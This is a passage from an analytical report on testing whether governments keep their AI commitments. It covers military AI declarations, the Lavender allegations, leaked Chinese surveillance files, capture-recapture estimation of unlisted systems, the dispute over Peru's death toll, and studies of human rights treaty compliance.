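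Researchers can also run the match in the other direction. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, propose linking past incidents to current deployments where someone can still act on the risk. Starting from the Dutch affair, a researcher could search every register for models that score benefit claims and check whether their inputs include nationality or a close substitute such as country of birth. If an agency has left the inputs field blank, she can ask about those inputs in a freedom-of-information request before anyone has lost their payments.

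## What can be learned about military and secret uses?

A freedom-of-information request about the inputs to an army's or intelligence service's model would probably fail. Armed forces classify most of what a researcher would want to know about their AI, including what it does, how often it is wrong and who acts on its output. The American inventory leaves out defence, and so do many statements of principle. The Council of Europe's treaty excludes it, the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, and the OECD's principles nominally cover defence but do not mention weapons or commanders.

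The AI that can do the most harm is also the hardest to check against what governments have promised. Researchers have to judge it by the few texts that governments have written about military AI, and most of the evidence comes from insiders, leaked files and the companies that supply the software.

### What governments have promised about military AI

The Political Declaration that the United States launched in 2023 applies not only to weapons but also to decision-support systems, which help commanders choose what to do, and even to payroll software, according to Steene and Jenks (2023) in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the text, so the commentary is good evidence of what the drafters meant. Endorsing states should provide legal reviews, training and a way to switch systems off.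 They should also give each system explicit and well-defined uses, test it rigorously for those uses throughout its life, and document it well enough for an audit.

Some of these clauses are narrower than they look. The audit clause provides for audits only by a state's own defence personnel, and Steene and Jenks explain that the drafters did not intend to give anyone else access. The clause on senior officials covers the development and fielding of high-consequence systems but not their use in operations. States promise a responsible human chain of command and staff trained well enough to make "appropriate context-informed judgments", but no clause requires a person to approve each strike.

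The newer text, *Pathways to Action*, comes from the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which Spain hosted in A Coruña in February 2026. It is more explicit about human involvement, stating that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement" and that the right degree of involvement depends partly on training and fatigue. It also recommends legal reviews, risk assessments before use, audit trails and incident reporting. But the endorsers only "invite" governments, companies and others to do this, and they would share information about their oversight "where consistent with national security".

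### Who endorsed, and who declined

The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) named the 45 states that had joined the United States by November of that year. China, Russia, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Israel had still not joined in March 2024, according to The Blaze. In October 2024, the Pentagon's deputy secretary said the total was close to 60, DefenseScoop reported.

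Fewer countries have endorsed the 2026 document than endorsed the 2023 and 2024 texts. Of the 85 countries at the 2026 summit, 35 signed at first, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Later that month RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40. The official list, Spain's Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), now has 45 countries, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Ukraine and Pakistan. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not on it. By RSIS's count, more than 50 countries endorsed the first summit's text in 2023 and more than 60 endorsed the second's in 2024.

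A researcher can test the United States against the 2023 declaration but not against the 2026 text, which has clearer wording on human judgement. Neither text applies to China, so there is little to test it against beyond its 2021 position paper on military uses of AI.

### When did Israel endorse the declaration?

The most detailed public allegations about AI in war concern Israel's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Earlier that year, Israel had declined to endorse the first summit's text, Ynetnews reported. Israel was also not among the 45 states that had joined the American declaration by November, but it joined later. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, it said it had "recently endorsed" the declaration and listed legal reviews, senior oversight and a responsible human chain of command among the measures states should take.

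Israel therefore joined some time between March 2024 and that submission. The conduct that journalists have described in most detail took place in the autumn of 2023, so it can't have breached the declaration. But international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, applied to Israel throughout.

The early conduct is still a useful baseline for judging the declaration's effectiveness. But some of the officers who described the bombing of low-ranking militants in their homes said the army had stopped it by April 2024. They attributed this to American pressure, a wish to save bombs, and the fact that most homes in Gaza were already damaged or destroyed. A simple comparison of Israeli practice before and after endorsement could therefore make the declaration seem responsible for a change that had already happened.

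### The officers' account and the army's reply

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) is the main account. It is an investigation for +972 Magazine, which Israeli and Palestinian journalists run, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war in Gaza described a system called Lavender. It learned the characteristics of known militants, such as their communication patterns, and rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target. Four of the officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people.

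About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found 90% correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the reasons for a score. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when a target entered his family's home, and the air force bombed him there. Two officers said that the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

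One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could have cleared all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 10% error rate held for the entire list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The true figure could well be higher. The check counted affiliation with Hamas, a looser test than membership of its military wing, and a senior officer told +972 Magazine that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets. A 90% result at one threshold is not reliable evidence of accuracy at a lower one, where the scores are weaker.

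The army rejects this account. In April 2024 it told the Guardian that it has no AI that picks out terrorists or predicts who is likely to be one. The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) contains that statement, which describes Lavender as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The army's longer reply, IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, adds that no tool can be the sole basis for identifying a target. According to the army, an analyst must examine the intelligence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result, and a commander decides on the strike after weighing the expected harm to civilians in that case.

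Much of this reply concerns the rules, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be accurate. An army's written procedure can require an independent examination while its officers complete it in 20 seconds, which would be a clear case of decoupling. Opinio Juris, an international law blog, pointed out in *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) that the army did not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

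The two sides do contradict each other on whether the army predicts who is a militant, and some evidence on this point does not depend on unnamed officers. +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides from a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of an AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a system that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants, and said the army had used it in 2021. He didn't call it Lavender, and the army might have stopped using it by 2024, but the lecture makes the army's blanket denial hard to accept.

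They also contradict each other on civilian deaths, since a fixed allowance of 15 or 20 for every junior militant is incompatible with assessing each strike individually. No public evidence settles this disagreement. The officers' accounts differ in their details, as honest accounts usually do, and some of the officers defended the system, so it is less likely that they invented the story to discredit it.

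Later criticism adds less independent evidence than its volume suggests. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, argue that using Lavender systematically violates humanitarian law. But their description of Lavender's data draws on the same journalism, so if the six officers were wrong about how Lavender worked, the legal analysis would be wrong too.

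### Testing the declaration clause by clause

Suppose the declaration had applied to Israel in 2023. The table shows how far a researcher could get with the public evidence.

| Clause | Public evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reviews or similar steps | The army summarises its procedures but has published no review of Lavender | Undetermined |
| Senior oversight of development and fielding | Officers say the army approved wide use after a sample check, but not who approved it | Undetermined |
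| Training to guard against automation bias | Officers describe approvals that took seconds; the army says it trains its analysts | Fail, if the officers are right |
| Explicit, well-defined uses | Officers say that an auxiliary tool became the main source of targets and that the threshold moved | Fail, if the officers are right |
| Testing throughout the system's life | Officers describe a sample check before wide use, but little about later checks | Undetermined |
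| Documentation that defence staff can audit | None | Undetermined |

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the think tank RUSI, found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. This suggests the army fell short on testing, but an outsider would be unlikely to hear of such a process even if it existed.

The exact wording of the senior oversight clause matters. One officer said that he had added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. The clause does not cover the use of a system that the army has already fielded, so it does not apply to his decision, even though most readers would call that a failure of senior oversight. A researcher would have to rely on the vaguer clause that personnel should exercise "appropriate care".

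Since endorsing the declaration, Israel has also promised to release appropriate information about how it carries it out. The army's web page probably meets a minimum reading of that promise, though it contains no figures. Without naming anyone, the army could publish the number of people its tools suggested as targets and the share that analysts rejected. A rejection rate near zero would support the account of the officers who described themselves as a rubber stamp, while a rate of 30% would support the army's account.

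Even if an army passed on every clause, the result would not cover what critics care about most. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that when officers approve thousands of targets in seconds, a human signature on each strike is little evidence of who dies or how many. By 10 November 2023 the Israeli army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, at about three times the daily pace of the 2014 war. Ben Daniel is right about the limits of such clauses. They regulate procedures and do not cap total harm, so an army could follow them all and still kill far more civilians than before.

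His larger claim, that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI, is harder to establish. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and Israeli military officials reportedly accept a figure of around 70,000, but neither count shows how the army chose its targets. Ben Daniel also recounts that Prime Minister Netanyahu told his chief of staff he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. If so, the army might have done some of the bombing without any target list.

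The American and Israeli governments had both endorsed the declaration before they struck Iran in 2026, so timing is not an obstacle in this case, but there is much less evidence about AI. The two countries reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours. Access Now, a digital rights group that condemned the strikes, acknowledged that much about AI's precise role remained unclear. Without witnesses like the six officers, a researcher could not reach a verdict on most of the declaration's clauses.

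### What leaked files can prove

Leaks are the other main source on secret uses, and China has recently had two large ones. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes files from two companies that Benson and Goldstein's team at Vanderbilt University analysed. In August 2025 the team announced that it had found internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing firm that claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and the military. The files showed GoLaxy collecting social media data, building profiles of particular people, and using AI personas that adapt to each person to influence them.

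A month later, a much larger set of files from Geedge Networks appeared online. The company makes a commercial version of the "Great Firewall", China's system for censoring and monitoring the internet. According to Benson and Goldstein, its technology combines a person's internet traffic, location and social connections in one profile, and Geedge has exported systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. Its research teams were also exploring how to use large language models to predict what people they considered "harmful" would do next.

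Benson and Goldstein do not explain how the team established that the GoLaxy files were genuine. Researchers usually check whether names, dates and technical details match public records such as award notices, and whether people who worked at the company recognise the documents. Even if such checks showed that GoLaxy wrote the files, the claims in its sales pitches could still be false, because a company that wants military customers has good reason to exaggerate its abilities and client list.

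The Geedge files are stronger evidence in this respect, because they include minutes and progress reports that record setbacks. In 2024 the researchers complained of "GPU limitations", a shortage of the chips that AI needs, and turned to simpler methods. Benson and Goldstein use this to argue for stricter American export controls on chips, but the complaint is in the company's own records.

The Geedge files are also more recent than the police contracts that economists have studied. They run into 2024, well after China accepted UNESCO's rejection of AI for mass surveillance. A system that profiles every citizen would plainly be mass surveillance, but it is uncertain how much of it relied on AI and was in use. Benson and Goldstein write that current capabilities "remain unclear", and the predictive part may never have left the laboratory.

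A single leak can't show how common a practice is, even when it is genuine and detailed. Suppose a researcher picked one surveillance company at random and found that it profiled citizens for the state. If only 5% of such companies did this, she would have a 5% chance of picking one of them, so by the usual statistical standard the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. Finding the same at a second randomly chosen company would raise the lower limit only to about 22%. Leaks are also far from a random sample, since they come from companies with careless security or angry employees.

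### Testing censorship from outside

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank partly funded by the Australian defence department, has tried to cover more of China's domestic system. Its 2025 report *The Party's AI*, introduced in *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (Schneier, 2025), examines four areas in which the Communist Party expanded its use of AI fastest between 2023 and 2025: censorship of politically sensitive images, criminal justice, control of online information, and AI platforms that Chinese companies run abroad.

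ASPI chose areas with significant changes, new evidence or accelerating risks to human rights, and it cautions that they do not represent all Chinese uses of AI. The report can therefore establish that a practice exists, but the share of its cases that look abusive cannot be used to estimate the share in China as a whole.

Censorship is an exception, because outsiders can measure it without a leak. ASPI compared how language models from different countries describe the same picture. A researcher could extend this by drawing several hundred images at random from a defined set, such as news photographs of protests, and counting how often each model refuses to answer or leaves out the political content. That would give a rate with a known margin of error. But the rate would be for a company's product, and she would still need to show that government rules caused the omissions.

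### What disputes with suppliers reveal

Companies that sell AI to armies sometimes know things about its use that outsiders cannot find out. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The following month Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It said that it had not looked at the ministry's data, but that its business records supported parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

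This is better evidence than testimony alone, because Microsoft had a commercial interest in finding nothing. It also concerns a period after, or close to, Israel's endorsement of the Political Declaration. But the declaration has no clause against mass surveillance, and Israel left UNESCO at the end of 2018, before UNESCO adopted its recommendation. The ministry therefore broke a supplier's terms of use without clearly breaking any AI principle its government had endorsed.

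A dispute in the United States revealed less about actual use. In 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the department insisted on the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued.

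Department officials said that they had no interest in mass surveillance or autonomous weapons and objected to a company setting limits on the military. The dispute shows which restrictions the department would not accept in a contract, but it isn't evidence that the department was planning either use. One of those restrictions, on autonomous weapons, goes further than anything in the 2023 declaration, which lets endorsing states build fully autonomous weapons as long as they review, test and oversee them.

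## How can incomplete records be combined into an estimate?

Registers, contracts, incident reports and leaks each reveal some of the AI systems a government uses. Comparing them can give a rough idea of how many systems appear in none of them. If two lists share most of their entries, they probably include most of the systems in use, but if two long lists have almost nothing in common, both must be missing a lot.

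Biologists have used this reasoning since the 1890s to count fish. A biologist nets 60 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later she nets 30 fish, and 12 of them have marks. If the marked fish have mixed with the others, about 40% of the fish in the lake should have marks. She marked 60, so the lake holds about 150.

### From two lists to a total

For AI systems, a list takes the place of a net. Let n₁ be the number of systems on one list, n₂ the number on another, m the number on both, and N the unknown total. If the lists are independent, the share of the second list that also appears on the first should be about the same as the first list's share of all systems:

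m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N, so N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a country's procurement records list 60 police AI systems, its incident reports list 30, and 12 systems appear in both. The estimated total is 60 × 30 / 12, or 150 systems. The two sources together list 60 + 30 − 12, or 78, so an estimated 72 are missing from both. Multiplying the 48 systems found only in procurement records by the 18 found only in incident reports, then dividing by the 12 found in both, also gives 72.

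This would give a rough estimate of the total that the formula for the gap needs. With so few shared systems, a standard formula gives a wide 95% interval, about 93 to 196. That interval accounts only for chance and assumes that the method's other conditions hold, but with government records they often don't.

### Four ways the estimate can go wrong

The lists have to be independent, meaning that a system's presence on one must not change its chance of appearing on the other. But journalists who cover surveillance read tenders. Suppose reporters wrote about 6 of the 12 shared systems only because they had seen the tender. Without those 6 reports, the incident list would have 24 systems, 6 of them shared, and the estimate would be 60 × 24 / 6, or 240, so the original estimate of 150 would be far too low. If reporters instead prefer systems that nobody has disclosed, the overlap will be too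 small and the estimate too high.

The method fails completely when one list has been copied into the other. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) reports dropping a plan to estimate how many aviation accidents were missing from its dataset by comparing it with two global lists, because both lists had already been copied into the dataset. In the police example, if an incident database had imported all 60 procurement entries, the two lists would share all 60, and the formula would give the size of the database, as if nothing were missing. Carnegie's surveillance index and the economists' list of AI deals have a milder form of this problem because they share many sources.

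Systems should also have equal chances of appearing on a list. Suppose a country has 200 police systems, half in big cities and half in small towns, and each list includes 50% of the city systems and 10% of the others. Each list then has 60 systems, and 26 appear on both. The formula gives 138, nearly a third too low, because the more conspicuous city systems make up almost all of the overlap. The usual remedy is stratification, or making a separate estimate for each group. Here it gives 100 for the cities and 100 for the towns, which is correct. But the towns' estimate depends on a single shared system, and one more match would halve it. Even with stratification, the estimate leaves out systems that have no chance of appearing on any list, such as those an intelligence service built in secret.

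Records must also be matched accurately between the two lists. A contract for an "identity information collection system" and a news story about facial recognition may describe the same software. If the researcher misses 3 of the 12 matches, the estimate rises from 150 to 200, and if she adds 3 false ones, it falls to 120. Incident databases make matching harder because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, the AI Incident Database sometimes groups closely related events under one title, and the OECD's monitor picks up stories that combine several incidents. Both lists must also use the same definition, and every entry must be a real case, as the hospital study *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* requires of its two sources. A contract for software that the police never switched on would not qualify.

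The last condition is that the same systems stay in use throughout the study. Suppose the police always use 150 systems, but replace 50 of them between the periods covered by the procurement list and the incident list. Only about 40 of the 60 systems on the procurement list would still be in use, the incident list would include about 8 of them, and the formula would give 225. Using the same dates for both lists avoids most of this error.

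### What a third list adds

Two lists alone can't reveal whether they are independent, because the evidence would be the number of systems on neither, which is the unknown. A third list supplies part of it. Suppose freedom-of-information replies name 80 police systems:

| | In the replies | Not in the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement records and incident reports | 4 | 8 |
| Procurement records only | 16 | 32 |
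| Incident reports only | 6 | 12 |
| Neither | 54 | Unknown |

For the 80 systems in the replies, the researcher knows how many appear in both the procurement and incident lists, in each one alone, and in neither. If those two lists were independent, 4 × 54 would be about equal to 16 × 6. It is 2.25 times as large, so a system in the procurement records had 2.25 times the odds of appearing in incident reports as a system outside them. If the same is true of systems missing from the replies, the number on none of the three lists is 2.25 × 32 × 12 / 8, or 108. Adding the 132 systems that the lists name gives 240, the same total as when the researcher removed the reports that tenders had prompted.

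This works only if the relationship between two lists is the same for systems on the third list as for those missing from it. Nobody can test that assumption, and it can be badly wrong when several sources pass cases to one another. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, showed this with data on people in England who used heroin, other opiates or crack cocaine. Records of treatment, probation and arrests for possession contained 192,551 different people. Four models that fitted the data perfectly put the total at 288,000, 373,000, 404,000 and 927,000. The model usually chosen gave 927,000, which experts considered impossible.

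The likely cause was that the courts and police were sending people to treatment, so a single contact with the authorities could put someone on two lists. Jones and colleagues call this "precapture". The same could happen in the police example, where a tender might prompt a news report, which might then prompt a freedom-of-information request. Jones and colleagues advise researchers to choose sources that don't pass cases to each other, or at least to record dates and referrals so that they can remove such cases before making an estimate.

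Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, point out that every such estimate needs an untestable assumption about how the cases on the lists relate to the cases on none. They re-examined four lists containing 4,400 civilians killed in Kosovo between March and June 1999. An earlier analysis estimated 16,941 deaths by assuming that the most complex relationship among the four lists was absent. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues thought it more plausible that two of the lists were independent, because they came from interviews that the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch had conducted separately. Under that assumption, the estimate was 9,691.

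They then varied their assumption. If people missing from the Human Rights Watch list had 0.7 times the odds of appearing on the Bar Association's, the estimate rose to 12,942. This kind of sensitivity analysis is easy with two lists, because researchers only have to multiply the estimated unseen number by the odds ratio. In the police example, an odds ratio of 2 would double the 72 unseen systems to 144 and raise the total to 222. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues say researchers who can't justify any assumption should publish no estimate.

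### The dispute over Peru's dead

The best-known dispute over the method concerns Peru, where the state fought the Maoist Shining Path guerrillas from 1980 to 2000. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission had six lists of the dead and disappeared, from its own interviews, the national ombudsman, the Red Cross and three human rights groups. An 18-person team matched the records and found 21,951 different victims. In 2003 the commission's statisticians estimated the total at 69,280 and attributed more of the deaths to the Shining Path than to the state.

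Both findings shocked Peru, and the second had a weak basis in the data. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019) explains that most of the other organisations had recorded mainly killings by the state. Of 9,336 known Shining Path killings, 9,034 appeared only on the commission's own list, so the lists of these killings hardly overlapped. The statisticians instead estimated the total killed by the state and the Shining Path together, then subtracted an estimate for the state alone.

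The economist Silvio Rendon argued that the subtraction exaggerated the total. In a 2019 article, he made direct estimates for the 9 of the commission's 59 regional groups that had enough data, and extrapolated to the other 50. Ball, in *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC*, replied that the nine groups were unrepresentative, and that the commission had rejected the same approach in 2003 for that reason. By then, a government survey published in 2006 had also produced a new list with many more Shining Path killings.

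Ball's organisation, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), combined the new list with the old ones. According to HRDAG's *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019), the lists named 19,636 people whom the Shining Path had killed, after software assigned a likely killer to records without one. Rendon's estimate of all Shining Path killings was lower, at 18,341, even though the total must be at least as large as the documented part.

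Ball and his colleagues were defending their own work, but this argument is strong. It would fail only if they had missed a great many duplicates. They calculated that for Rendon's figure to be possible, even using only records that named the killer, the true number of matches would have to be 63% higher than the number they found. They also agreed with him that the 2003 study was wrong to treat records without a named killer as a separate category.

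HRDAG also tried the simple two-list method. The 2003 data and the new survey shared 4,340 Shining Path victims, 6,294 appeared only in the 2003 data, and 9,002 appeared only in the survey. The method suggests 13,055 undocumented victims and a total of 32,691. HRDAG warns against relying on this calculation because the lists were not independent and some victims were much likelier to appear than others. The full analysis, with up to seven lists, gave a similar total of about 34,000.

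Refuting Rendon's figure doesn't prove that the 2003 total is right. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues recommend an estimate of 58,234, with a 95% interval of 56,741 to 61,289, and get 65,958 with weaker starting assumptions. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) applied a different assumption to the commission's data and got 69,970, with an interval of 64,528 to 75,413. The two intervals don't overlap, so they clearly leave out much of the uncertainty.

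The finding about which group killed more people has held up better than the estimate of the total killed. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues put the probability that the Shining Path killed more people than the state at nearly 100% in their recommended analysis and about 90% in the other. A researcher who studies government AI may likewise be able to tell which of two uses has more failures without knowing how many either has.

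### One database with many sources

Incident databases pose a different problem, because one team of editors collects everything. Zens and Sigman (2026) addressed this in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, using the UN migration agency's records of deaths at sea, which note who reported each incident. They sorted these sources into four groups (international organisations, governments, charities and the media) and treated each group as a separate list.

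The agency had recorded 1,562 deadly incidents from 2014 to 2025. Zens and Sigman estimate that the actual number was between 2,170 and 2,952, and that incidents with fewer deaths were more likely to go unrecorded. Their model allows for links between lists, since the media may draw on government press releases.

A researcher could sort the reports in the AI Incident Database in the same way, perhaps into court filings, official reports, campaign groups and the press. But an editor who already has a good news story may not look for the court filing, and the researcher would then wrongly conclude that the court had no record of the case. Zens and Sigman acknowledge this problem in their own data. They also say that their estimate covers only incidents that are missing from the agency's database but might have been found by a different team. An estimate from the AI Incident Database would have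 the same limit.

### Conduct as a hidden quantity

Overlapping lists can yield a count of systems, but much of the evidence about governments comes as grades, and the share of abuses that graders learn about can change over time. Suppose a state tortured 400 people in 1985 and monitors learned of a quarter of the cases. In 2005 it tortured 200 people, but better-staffed monitors learned of half. They would have recorded 100 cases in each year and might have given the state the same grade, even though it tortured half as many people in 2005.

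Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, set out to correct for this. Scores based on the annual reports of Amnesty International and the U.S. State Department had shown no improvement in 35 years. Fariss argued that monitors had become stricter, because they looked harder for abuse, looked in more places and classified more acts as abuse. His model treats a state's true conduct as a hidden quantity (statisticians call it a latent variable) that affects several imperfect indicators. In simplified form:

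gradeᵢⱼₜ = βⱼ × conductᵢₜ − strictnessⱼₜ + error

Here i is the state, j the indicator and t the year. The coefficient βⱼ measures how closely indicator j follows true conduct. A state's grade can fall because its conduct got worse or because the grader got stricter, and a single indicator isn't enough to tell which happened.

To separate changes in abuse from changes in reporting standards, Fariss also used records of particular events, such as mass killings, which researchers revise as evidence emerges. He assumed that the standard for these records stayed constant, while the standard behind the annual reports could change each year. If the event records improve while the report scores stay flat, he infers from the model that the reports became stricter. By his estimates, respect for people's physical safety has improved worldwide since about 1980. In *The Trajectory of Public Opinion about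 Torture*, the political scientist Will Moore says that governments cut back the worst abuses under pressure, and monitors turned to less severe ones.

The political scientists David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that rare mass killings drove the result. When they replaced the data on lesser abuses such as torture with random numbers, the model still produced the improving trend. When they relaxed its assumption about standards, the trend disappeared. Fariss rebutted them line by line and said they had provided little evidence for their argument. They disagree largely about whether a fall in mass killing is evidence about torture. Fariss's basic point, that an unchanged score can hide a change in conduct, doesn't depend on the answer.

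The same problem affects any scorecard for government AI. The Global Index lowers the Netherlands' score for misuse that Dutch journalists and courts exposed, so a model of this kind would include a measure of how closely outsiders can watch each state. Like Fariss's model, it would also need at least one indicator whose standard doesn't change, such as an annual audit that applies the same written test to a random sample of systems. Without one, the model couldn't distinguish new misuse of AI from new press coverage of existing misuse.

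The model gives only a relative score. It could show that one state treats people better than another, or better than it did five years ago, but not what share of a state's systems fail. To estimate that share, a researcher has to go back to lists of systems.

### A protocol for one country and one use

A researcher might test whether police facial recognition in one country during one year followed the OECD's clause on challenging an AI system's output. She starts by publishing her test, which a deployment passes only if officers who stop someone tell that person that software matched their face and how to contest the match. She also decides what counts as one system (say, one police force using one product) and what counts as evidence of use. If she settled any of this after seeing the results, she could choose rules that gave the answer she wanted.

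Different people search the procurement records and the incident reports without seeing each other's lists. They note the date of each entry and anything that prompted it, such as a news story that mentions a tender. The best third source would be freedom-of-information requests to a randomly chosen third of police forces, because tenders and news coverage can't influence a random selection. If every chosen force answered fully, the researcher could estimate the total by multiplying the number of systems they reported by three. Some will refuse, so the researcher should also publish the number of refusals.

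Two people separately match the lists by force, supplier and date, and the researcher makes one estimate with the doubtful matches and one without them. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues took another precaution worth copying when they divided Peru into smaller regions. The author who drew the boundaries didn't know the estimates, so he could not choose them to give a convenient total.

Suppose the 78 police systems in the earlier example all use facial recognition, and the researcher has tested each of them. Failures are more likely to reach the news, so she makes a separate estimate for each verdict:

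| Verdict | Procurement records | Incident reports | Both | Seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 20 | 18 | 8 | 30 | 45 |
| Pass | 20 | 6 | 2 | 24 | 60 |
| Undetermined | 20 | 6 | 2 | 24 | 60 |

Estimating the groups separately raises the total from 150 to 165, because the single estimate ignored the difference between them. The gap is between 27% and 64%, depending on how many of the undetermined systems fail. The same calculation for only the 78 systems on the two lists gives 38% to 69%, which is too high because the lists include two-thirds of the failing systems but only 40% of the others.

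She then repeats the calculation assuming that tenders prompt news reports, using the odds ratio of 2.25 from the three-list example. If this applies to all the systems, the total rises to about 274, but the gap barely changes, at 23% to 62%. If it applies only to the failing systems, the gap is 35% to 67%. She should therefore publish a range of at least 23% to 67%, along with the number of undetermined cases. The undetermined systems account for about 40 percentage points of that range, so she would learn more by getting their paperwork than by refining the statistics.

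The range should also allow for chance, because the estimates for the passing and undetermined systems each depend on only two shared entries. A third match in either group would cut its estimate from 60 to 40. If she can't defend any assumption about how the lists are related, she should publish no total and report only that at least 30 of the country's police facial recognition systems fail the test.

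## Does signing change what governments do?

If between 23% and 67% of a country's police facial recognition systems fail a test, that range measures the gap between what the country promised and what it does. It doesn't show whether signing changed what the country does. A country with a narrow gap may have behaved the same way before it signed, and a country with a wide gap may have improved a great deal because it signed.

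To know what a promise caused, a researcher has to estimate what the government would have done without it. Political scientists have tried to do this for human rights treaties, the closest precedent for AI principles. Both concern how a government treats people under its own control, so other states lose little when it breaks its commitments and have little reason to punish it.

### Promises that are easy to keep

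In the early 1990s several scholars of international law noticed that states mostly comply with treaties, even though violators seldom face punishment, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that states choose which treaties to write, so they may comply because the treaties require little of them. They compared the scholars' reasoning to that of a school board member who finds that an orchestra makes no more mistakes than it did before its rehearsals were cut by three-quarters. She decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces.

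Downs and colleagues defined a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries that each charge 100% tariffs agree to cut them, and each threatens to abandon the deal for a time if the other cheats. The threat of a breakdown lasting two periods is enough to protect a 5% cut, but even the threat of a permanent one can't protect a cut of more than about 37%. Perfect compliance with the 5% deal would therefore be poor evidence that the two countries could keep a deeper one.

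The high marks that G7 and G20 governments earn for keeping their AI promises are easy to explain, since most of those promises were to hold discussions. The EU's ratification of the Council of Europe's AI treaty also changes little for private companies, because the EU will apply it to them through its existing AI Act.

The theory fits human rights less well, because states often sign human rights treaties they are already breaking. According to *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations*, 83% of states violated the UN Convention against Torture in an average year between 1987 and 2004, and 81% violated it in the year they ratified it. Downs and colleagues were writing about treaties on matters such as tariffs and weapons, where a breach hurts the other parties and a state has reason to avoid promises it can't keep. A government that tortures its own citizens can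 ratify the Convention against Torture with few consequences.

### What happened after states ratified human rights treaties

Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, examined 166 countries' records on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the share of women in parliament over nearly forty years. Countries that had ratified a treaty generally had better records than those that had not. But this could be because rich, peaceful democracies ratify more treaties and abuse fewer people. So she tested whether each country's record was better than its wealth, wars, level of democracy and previous year's record would predict.

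She found no treaty that was reliably linked to better conduct, and several that were linked to worse conduct. Some of the links to worse conduct depended on how she set up her model. Ratifying the Genocide Convention was associated with more killing only when the model allowed for lasting differences between countries, and ratifying the Convention against Torture was associated with more torture only when it did not. Her findings of no link were more consistent across models. Full democracies were a partial exception. Those that ratified the Genocide Convention, for example, had better records than expected, but those that ratified the Convention against Torture had worse ones.

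Hathaway suggested that a treaty lets a government express a position as well as setting a rule for it to follow. If other countries reward the government for its position and nobody checks its conduct, ratifying can relieve the pressure to change. She also accepted that governments with worse records may be more inclined to ratify, or that outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

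Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They graded each state's use of murder, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment on a five-point scale, based mainly on the U.S. State Department's annual reports, and counted how many of six core UN treaties it had ratified. By their estimates, an average autocracy had a 28% chance of practising widespread repression if it had ratified none of the treaties and a 42% chance if it had ratified all six. For an average democracy, the chances were 18% and 30%.

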